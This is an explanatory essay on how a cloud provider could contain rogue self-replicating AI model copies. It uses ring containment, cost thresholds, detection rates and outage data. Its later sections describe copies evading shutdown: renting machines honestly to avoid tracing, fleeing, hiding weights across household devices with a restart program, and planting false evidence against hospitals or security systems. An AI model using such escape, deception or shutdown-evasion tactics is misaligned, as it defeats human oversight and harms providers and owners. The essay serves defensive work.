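Suppose a mid-sized cloud provider with about 36,000 hosts finds a rogue copy on a rented accelerator server. The copy had stolen a key from one of the provider's customers, a small software company, and used it to start the server at the company's expense. The model is public and fits on one accelerator. The provider has already cut off the server and must decide what to do about the machines near it. The numbers here are illustrative. A real provider would need its own estimates, which could change the answer.

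### Six possible rings

The table lists six rings the provider could draw. It counts each host only in the first ring that includes it, so no host is counted twice. Here q is the chance that a host in a given ring already carries a hidden copy.

| Ring | Hosts | q | Expected hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same account | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Shared credential | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Same unpatched software | 500 | 0.8% | 4 |
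| Same subnet | 250 | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| Same data centre | 5,000 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Rest of the provider | 30,000 | 0.005% | 1.5 |

The account ring is the riskiest because the stolen key also opens the company's other machines. The next 40 hosts belong to clients of a contractor who used one password for all of them. Hosts in the third ring run the same outdated web software as a machine the copy attacked. The subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses, ranks low because cloud providers usually stop one customer's machines from reaching another's over the local network.

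The first two rings contain five of the roughly twelve hidden copies but only 50 hosts, while the last two contain 2.5 copies among 35,000 hosts.

A ring based on location can fail even when the copies form a simple chain. In the experiment where a model spread from Canada to three other countries, Air and colleagues used one provider for the American and Finnish machines and two others for the Canadian and Indian ones. If someone had found the American copy first, shutting down its data centre would have caught none of the other copies, and shutting down its whole provider would have caught only the Finnish one.

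### Why rings grow faster on networks than on land

On land, the area of a ring grows with the square of its radius. If farms are evenly spread and 20 lie within one kilometre of an infected farm, about 80 lie within two kilometres and 180 within three. On a network, each step can multiply the number of hosts. If every host has 20 contacts, three steps can reach roughly 8,000 hosts (20 × 20 × 20). The table gives a slightly lower figure because one of each host's contacts is the host through which it was reached.

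| Kilometres or steps | Farms in the ring | Hosts in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 400 |
| 3 | 180 | 7,620 |

Real rings are usually smaller, because a host and its contacts often share contacts. If only five of each contact's contacts are new, three steps reach 620 hosts. A few widely connected machines can make a ring larger. An administrator's laptop that can log in to 2,000 servers adds all of them in one step.

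The chance of infection also falls with each step. If a copy has a 5% chance of infecting each of its host's 20 contacts, R is 1, and q is 5% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and about 0.01% at the third. Each step contains about one infected host, but to catch it the provider would have to act on 20 hosts at the first step, 380 at the second and 7,220 at the third.

The provider can avoid most of this growth by widening the ring only around hosts where it finds another copy. But each step then has to wait for an inspection, and a fast copy could move on in the meantime.

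### When acting on a host pays

Let c be the loss from acting on a healthy host, and L the loss avoided by acting on an infected one. If a host has a chance q of infection, acting on it avoids an average loss of qL and causes an average loss of (1 − q)c. Acting pays when

qL > (1 − q)c, or q > c / (L + c).

Suppose a hidden copy and its descendants would do $50,000 of damage (L) before someone stopped them. If shutting down and wiping a healthy host costs $500, the threshold for q is 500/50,500, or about 1%. The provider could then shut down 99 healthy hosts for every infected one and still roughly break even. The threshold falls to about 0.2% for isolating a host for a few hours, which costs $100, and to about 0.04% for replacing its credentials, which costs $20.

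L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it can change the answer. Shutting down the data-centre ring would be worthwhile if L were above $2.5 million, and shutting down the rest of the provider would be worthwhile if L were above $10 million. NotPetya, a worm that spread in 2017, caused over $10 billion of damage, according to Guan and colleagues. Shutting down all 36,000 hosts would cost about $18 million, which would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of another NotPetya by 0.2 percentage points. But almost any shutdown looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is large enough, so a provider that uses this argument should have some evidence that the copy could do that much damage.

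### Hardening, isolation and shutdown compared

The thresholds above assume that every measure avoids the whole $50,000. That is reasonable for shutting down and wiping an infected host. Isolation leaves the copy in place, where it can still destroy the owner's data or resume if someone carelessly reconnects the host, so suppose isolation avoids $40,000. Replacing credentials may avoid only $5,000, because a copy that is already running can often read the new ones.

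The next table shows the net gain, in thousands of dollars, from applying each measure to a whole ring. It counts only the hidden copies already in the ring.

| Ring | Replace credentials | Isolate | Shut down and wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same account | 15 | 119 | 147 |
| Shared credential | 9 | 76 | 81 |
| Same unpatched software | 10 | 110 | −48 |
| Same subnet | −4 | −15 | −112 |
| Same data centre | −95 | −460 | −2,450 |
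| Rest of the provider | −592 | −2,940 | −14,924 |

These figures leave out the other purpose of a ring, which is to give the copies fewer hosts to infect. Suppose the number of copies in each ring would double before the provider could finish its work. Isolating or shutting down the ring prevents all the new infections. Replacing credentials prevents half of them, because a copy can also spread through the software flaw. Each infection prevented saves another $50,000.

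| Ring | Replace credentials | Isolate | Shut down and wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same account | 90 | 269 | 297 |
| Shared credential | 59 | 176 | 181 |
| Same unpatched software | 110 | 310 | 152 |
| Same subnet | 3 | −2 | −100 |

Every measure still loses money in the two outermost rings. Even replacing credentials loses $70,000 in the data-centre ring.

With the second purpose included, the best plan is to shut down the first two rings, isolate the hosts with the unpatched software and replace credentials on the subnet. Owners of healthy machines would lose a total of about $77,000. Shutting down the software ring is now also better than doing nothing, but isolating it gains twice as much, so a provider that compared a shutdown only with doing nothing would choose the wrong measure.

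Isolating the hosts in the first two rings instead of shutting them down would reduce the gain by only about $32,000, and the provider could reconnect any host that turned out to be healthy. Since q is a rough guess, it would be sensible to isolate all 550 hosts in the first three rings at once and then wipe only those that fail an inspection.

If acting on a healthy host saves an average of B by preventing later infections, the threshold becomes (c − B) / (L + c − B). When B is greater than c, acting is worthwhile even if q is zero. This is usually true of vaccination, and it is why hardening with a small c can make sense on hosts that almost certainly have no copy.

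### Inspecting hosts before shutting them down

Suppose the provider has an automatic check, working from outside the host, that detects 90% of hidden copies and wrongly flags 2% of healthy hosts. In the software ring it would flag about 14 of the 500 hosts, and 3.6 of those would be infected on average. For a flagged host, q rises from 0.8% to about 27%, which easily justifies a shutdown. For the other 486, q falls to about 0.08%, so the provider could reconnect them.

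A check like this also makes it affordable to cover the outer rings. It would flag about 100 hosts in the data-centre ring, with a q of 0.9%, which is high enough to justify isolating them. In the rest of the provider it would flag about 600, with a q of 0.2%, which is roughly the break-even point for isolation. Checking both rings at $1 per host would cost $35,000 and find 2.25 copies on average.

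The 2% may be optimistic. Because the model is public, honest customers could have the same weights on their servers, and busy accelerators are normal at a provider that rents them out. If the check flagged 20% of healthy hosts, it would flag about 103 in the software ring, with a q of only 3.5%. The provider also cannot read the memory of some rented machines, so for those it would have to rely on network traffic and billing records, or ask the customer to look.

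### The cost of missing one copy

Air and colleagues point out that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because defenders have to disable every copy. If there are n copies and defenders have a chance m of missing each one, the chance of clearing them all is

(1 − m)ⁿ,

assuming that the misses are independent. With 50 copies and a 2% chance of missing each, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

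| Chance of missing each copy | 12 copies | 50 copies | 200 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 2% | 78% | 36% | 2% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |

By this standard, the plan with the best net gain does poorly. Even if it removed every copy from the first three rings, an average of 2.75 copies would remain in the other three, and the chance that none remained would be about 6%. Running the automatic check on every host outside the first two rings, and wiping the infected hosts it found, would raise the chance of clearing the whole provider to about 50%.

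The break-even rule does not account for this because it gives every copy the same value. Removing one of 50 copies slows the outbreak slightly, while removing the last one ends it. L for the remaining copies should rise as their number falls, and the provider should be willing to search rings that did not seem worthwhile at the start.

Even an incomplete clearance gives defenders time to patch the flaw and search again. If one copy of 50 survives and the number doubles every three days, it takes about 17 days to get back to 50. A second search that also misses 2% of copies, independently of the first, would raise the chance of finding all 50 from 36% to 98%. But the same copies may escape both searches. If the method cannot detect 1% of copies, repeating it cannot raise the chance above about 60%, and a different kind of search would help more.

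Because this model is public, somebody could restart the outbreak even after a complete clearance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model that fits on unmonitored hardware.

### What real outages suggest about collateral damage

The $500 for shutting down a healthy host is probably too low. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024). The head of Parametrix, an insurance analytics company, put the worldwide loss at about $15 billion, according to TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*. That is roughly $1,800 per device. The losses listed by industry add up to about $5 billion, or $600 per device, so they presumably cover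 fewer companies.

At $1,800 per host, the threshold for a shutdown rises to about 3.5%. The first two rings are still above it, but shutting down the software ring looks even less worthwhile.

Estimates for two later outages are lower, though they measure different things.

| Outage | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About $15 billion | Financial losses worldwide |
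| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | Up to $581 million | Losses, as estimated by CyberCube |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Under $100 million to $700 million | Insured losses only |

CyberCube, which analyses cyber risks for insurers, made the Amazon estimate, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *After AWS, Microsoft Faces Wide Azure Outage Before Earnings*. The Microsoft range comes from Howard's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). Insurers pay only part of what an outage costs. Anderson Economic Group estimated that several outages, mostly in November 2026 and including Microsoft's, cost the US more than $6 billion in total, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026).

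Insurance would do little for the owners in a ring. Howard reports that policies covering a failure at an outside provider commonly pay only after a waiting period of eight to twelve hours. The Microsoft outage lasted longer than that, at 38 hours, about 18 of them severe, but an owner whose healthy server was isolated for six hours would probably get nothing.

Losses also rise faster than the number of hosts. A shop with ten servers may hardly notice the loss of one, but it has to close if it loses all ten. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a survey that puts the average cost of a high-impact business outage at $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, ten such outages would cost customers more in one hour than the $18 million the example assumes for the whole provider. The survey probably reflects large companies, but shutting down the whole provider would also take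 down the backup machines that keep the cost of a small ring low.

Switching off hosts can even bring down the ones left running. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the November outage to a hidden Windows defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity just as extra traffic arrived. A ring also reduces capacity. If 100 servers are each 70% busy and defenders remove 35, the other 65 face a load equal to 108% of their capacity. The provider should therefore check each service's spare capacity before isolating its hosts, and isolate them in stages where there is too little, even though this gives a copy more time.

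### Hospitals and emergency services

An average cost per host is misleading when a few hosts support hospitals or emergency services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions to internet services at 759 US hospitals. Of the nearly 1,100 services affected, 58.5% were non-clinical or impossible to categorise, which leaves about 450 with some clinical role. The study measured only which services went down, so it cannot show how many patients were harmed.

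The Microsoft outage mainly disrupted email and office software. *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* (Sellers, 2026) reports that sheriff's offices, courts and hospitals lost email. *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (ABC News, 2026) reports that New York City's emergency management department warned residents they might have trouble reaching city agencies, while a Toronto hospital network said patient care was unaffected. These organisations could mostly work around the loss of email, but they would find it harder to do without the servers that hold medical records or dispatch ambulances.

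Some harm would be hard to foresee. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that 15 guests at a German theme park hotel were injured after the outage blocked warnings about chlorine. A provider could not tell from a list of servers that one of them passes on alarms from a swimming pool.

The break-even rule can handle a critical host if someone has identified it. If isolating a hospital's server could cause $500,000 of harm, and L is still $50,000, isolation breaks even at a q of about 91%. The provider should inspect such a host first and move its work to a clean machine before disconnecting it. The host shouldn't be permanently exempt, because a copy could look for exempt hosts and hide there. For dependencies that nobody has listed, the best protection is to warn customers, even if only a few minutes in advance, give them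 a number to call, and reconnect quickly if someone reports danger. The copy could also see a warning, so the provider should send it through a channel that the affected hosts can't read.

### Copies that rent machines honestly

In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. A copy of such an agent could earn money, open a new account for each server and spread its accounts over many providers. If it never reused a credential or broke into anything, the account ring would contain one host, and the other five rings would contain copies only by coincidence. Defenders would then trace almost none of the onward infections, so the ring condition would fail and no ring could control the outbreak.

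Later work mostly supports this worry. *The Closing Window* says that shutting down a dangerous model with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that tracking down rogue AIs could be effectively impossible, though it considers shutdown fairly straightforward if the AI runs only in data centres. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. METR expected that to change as models improved, and models have improved a good deal since.

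Defenders can respond by looking for what the copies still have in common. Each one needs income, a payment method and an accelerator. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, 1,000 copies would cost about $1.5 million a month. To earn that much, the copies would have to deal with a great many customers or victims, and the money would have to pass through banks or payment companies. Those companies could see links between accounts at different providers that no single provider could.

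*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes strict identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, at cloud providers, financial services and online job sites. If copies spread only by renting and such checks blocked 80% of new rentals, an R of 2 would fall to 0.4. But a copy whose first application fails can apply elsewhere, and it could pay a person to sign up for it. Most providers would therefore need to run the checks and share information about failed applications. The checks would also burden honest customers, particularly those without standard documents.

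This objection rules out rings as a complete defence. A ring can catch copies that break in or reuse accounts, but it does little against a careful copy that can pay for the computers it rents. Such a copy would still have to give up the faster and cheaper ways of spreading, which would limit the outbreak's growth.

### Copies that flee, hide or leave false evidence

A copy that notices a shutdown may flee, as badgers may have done during culls, so the provider should isolate all the suspect hosts at once. Copies that moved before anyone detected them are harder to deal with. Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue AI could split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that would monitor the news and restart the AI when defenders seemed to be relaxing their measures.

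Putting the pieces back together would take time and produce unusual traffic, so this plan could easily fail. But it might still work, so a quiet week is weak evidence that the defenders have succeeded. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until defenders have confirmed that the threat is gone. In the example, the provider could reconnect isolated hosts with limits on large transfers and new logins, then lift the limits over several weeks. That would help only with hosts the provider controls, not with a television box in somebody's home.

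Repeated searches may also leave the copies that are hardest to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which evade detection better will outcompete the others. Suppose that 40 of 50 copies are easy to find and defenders miss 1% of them, while the other ten hide well and defenders miss 30%. On average, 3.4 copies survive, and about 88% of those are good at hiding. If their descendants inherit the same mix of hiding ability, the chance of missing a copy rises from 7% in the first search to about 27% in the next.

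This argument depends on copies passing on their differences. Copies of one model have the same weights, so at first they may differ only in their instructions, tools and luck, but they can pass on their instructions. In the Palisade chain, each copy forwarded the original prompt to the next, and a capable copy could add advice on hiding. Defenders should therefore change their search methods between rounds and study how the survivors escaped.

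A copy could also plant evidence on healthy hosts, such as fake login records or an unused file of weights, so that defenders shut them down. The break-even rule gives some protection, because with a 1% threshold for shutdown, a copy would have to plant about 99 false traces for every true one before acting on every trace stopped being worthwhile. For isolation at $100, it would need about 500. These ratios hold only for ordinary hosts. A copy that wanted to cause harm would choose an expensive target, such as a hospital or the provider's own security systems.

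The best response to false traces is to require evidence from records the copy can't alter. A provider's billing system and network equipment keep records outside the host, which defenders can compare with what they find inside. If a host holds a suspicious file but has never used its accelerator or received a large transfer, the file is probably a decoy or inactive. Defenders can then isolate the host and inspect it before deciding whether to wipe it. False traces could also cause trouble between countries. In the crisis exercises by Smith and colleagues, working out who was responsible for an attack emerged as a central need for an international response.

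### Owners who stop reporting

The software company might have been the first to notice the copy, because the server appeared on its bill. If reporting a copy leads the provider to shut down everything nearby, owners may prefer to delete the copy themselves without reporting it. Nobody seems to have measured how owners would respond to such a policy.

Suppose an owner has 50 machines and finds a rogue copy on one. If the owner reports it, the provider shuts down all 50, which costs the owner $500 each, or $25,000 in total. Staying silent costs an average of $5,000 in extra bills and damage, and there is a 20% chance that the provider finds out anyway and shuts down all 50. The average cost of silence is then $10,000, so the owner has a financial reason to hide the copy. If the provider only isolates the machines, at $100 each, reporting costs $5,000 and silence costs an average of $6,000,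 so the owner saves money by reporting.

An owner who stays silent about a rogue copy gives it more time to spread to other people's computers. When the number of copies doubles every three days, one copy will have become two if the owner reports it on day three, but about ten if the provider has to find it without help on day ten. A harsh ring that discourages reporting can therefore lead to more infections overall, even if it works perfectly on each case the provider learns about.

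The provider could encourage reporting by compensating owners. If it refunded $400 of the $500 for each healthy machine, reporting would cost the owner $5,400 even with a full shutdown. The provider could also promise not to charge for computing that a copy stole or to penalise owners who report promptly. As in 2001, compensation would attract some false claims, so the provider would need to keep payments below the owner's actual loss.

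Owners who do report may still work around the measures. Sellers suggests that staff workarounds during the Microsoft outage may be a larger risk for insurers than the outage itself. Staff at an isolated company might move files and passwords to personal accounts, which would give a hidden copy new ways out of the ring. A provider could reduce the temptation by offering each isolated customer a clean temporary machine with new credentials. For most of the 550 hosts in the first three rings, that would probably cost less than a day of lost work.
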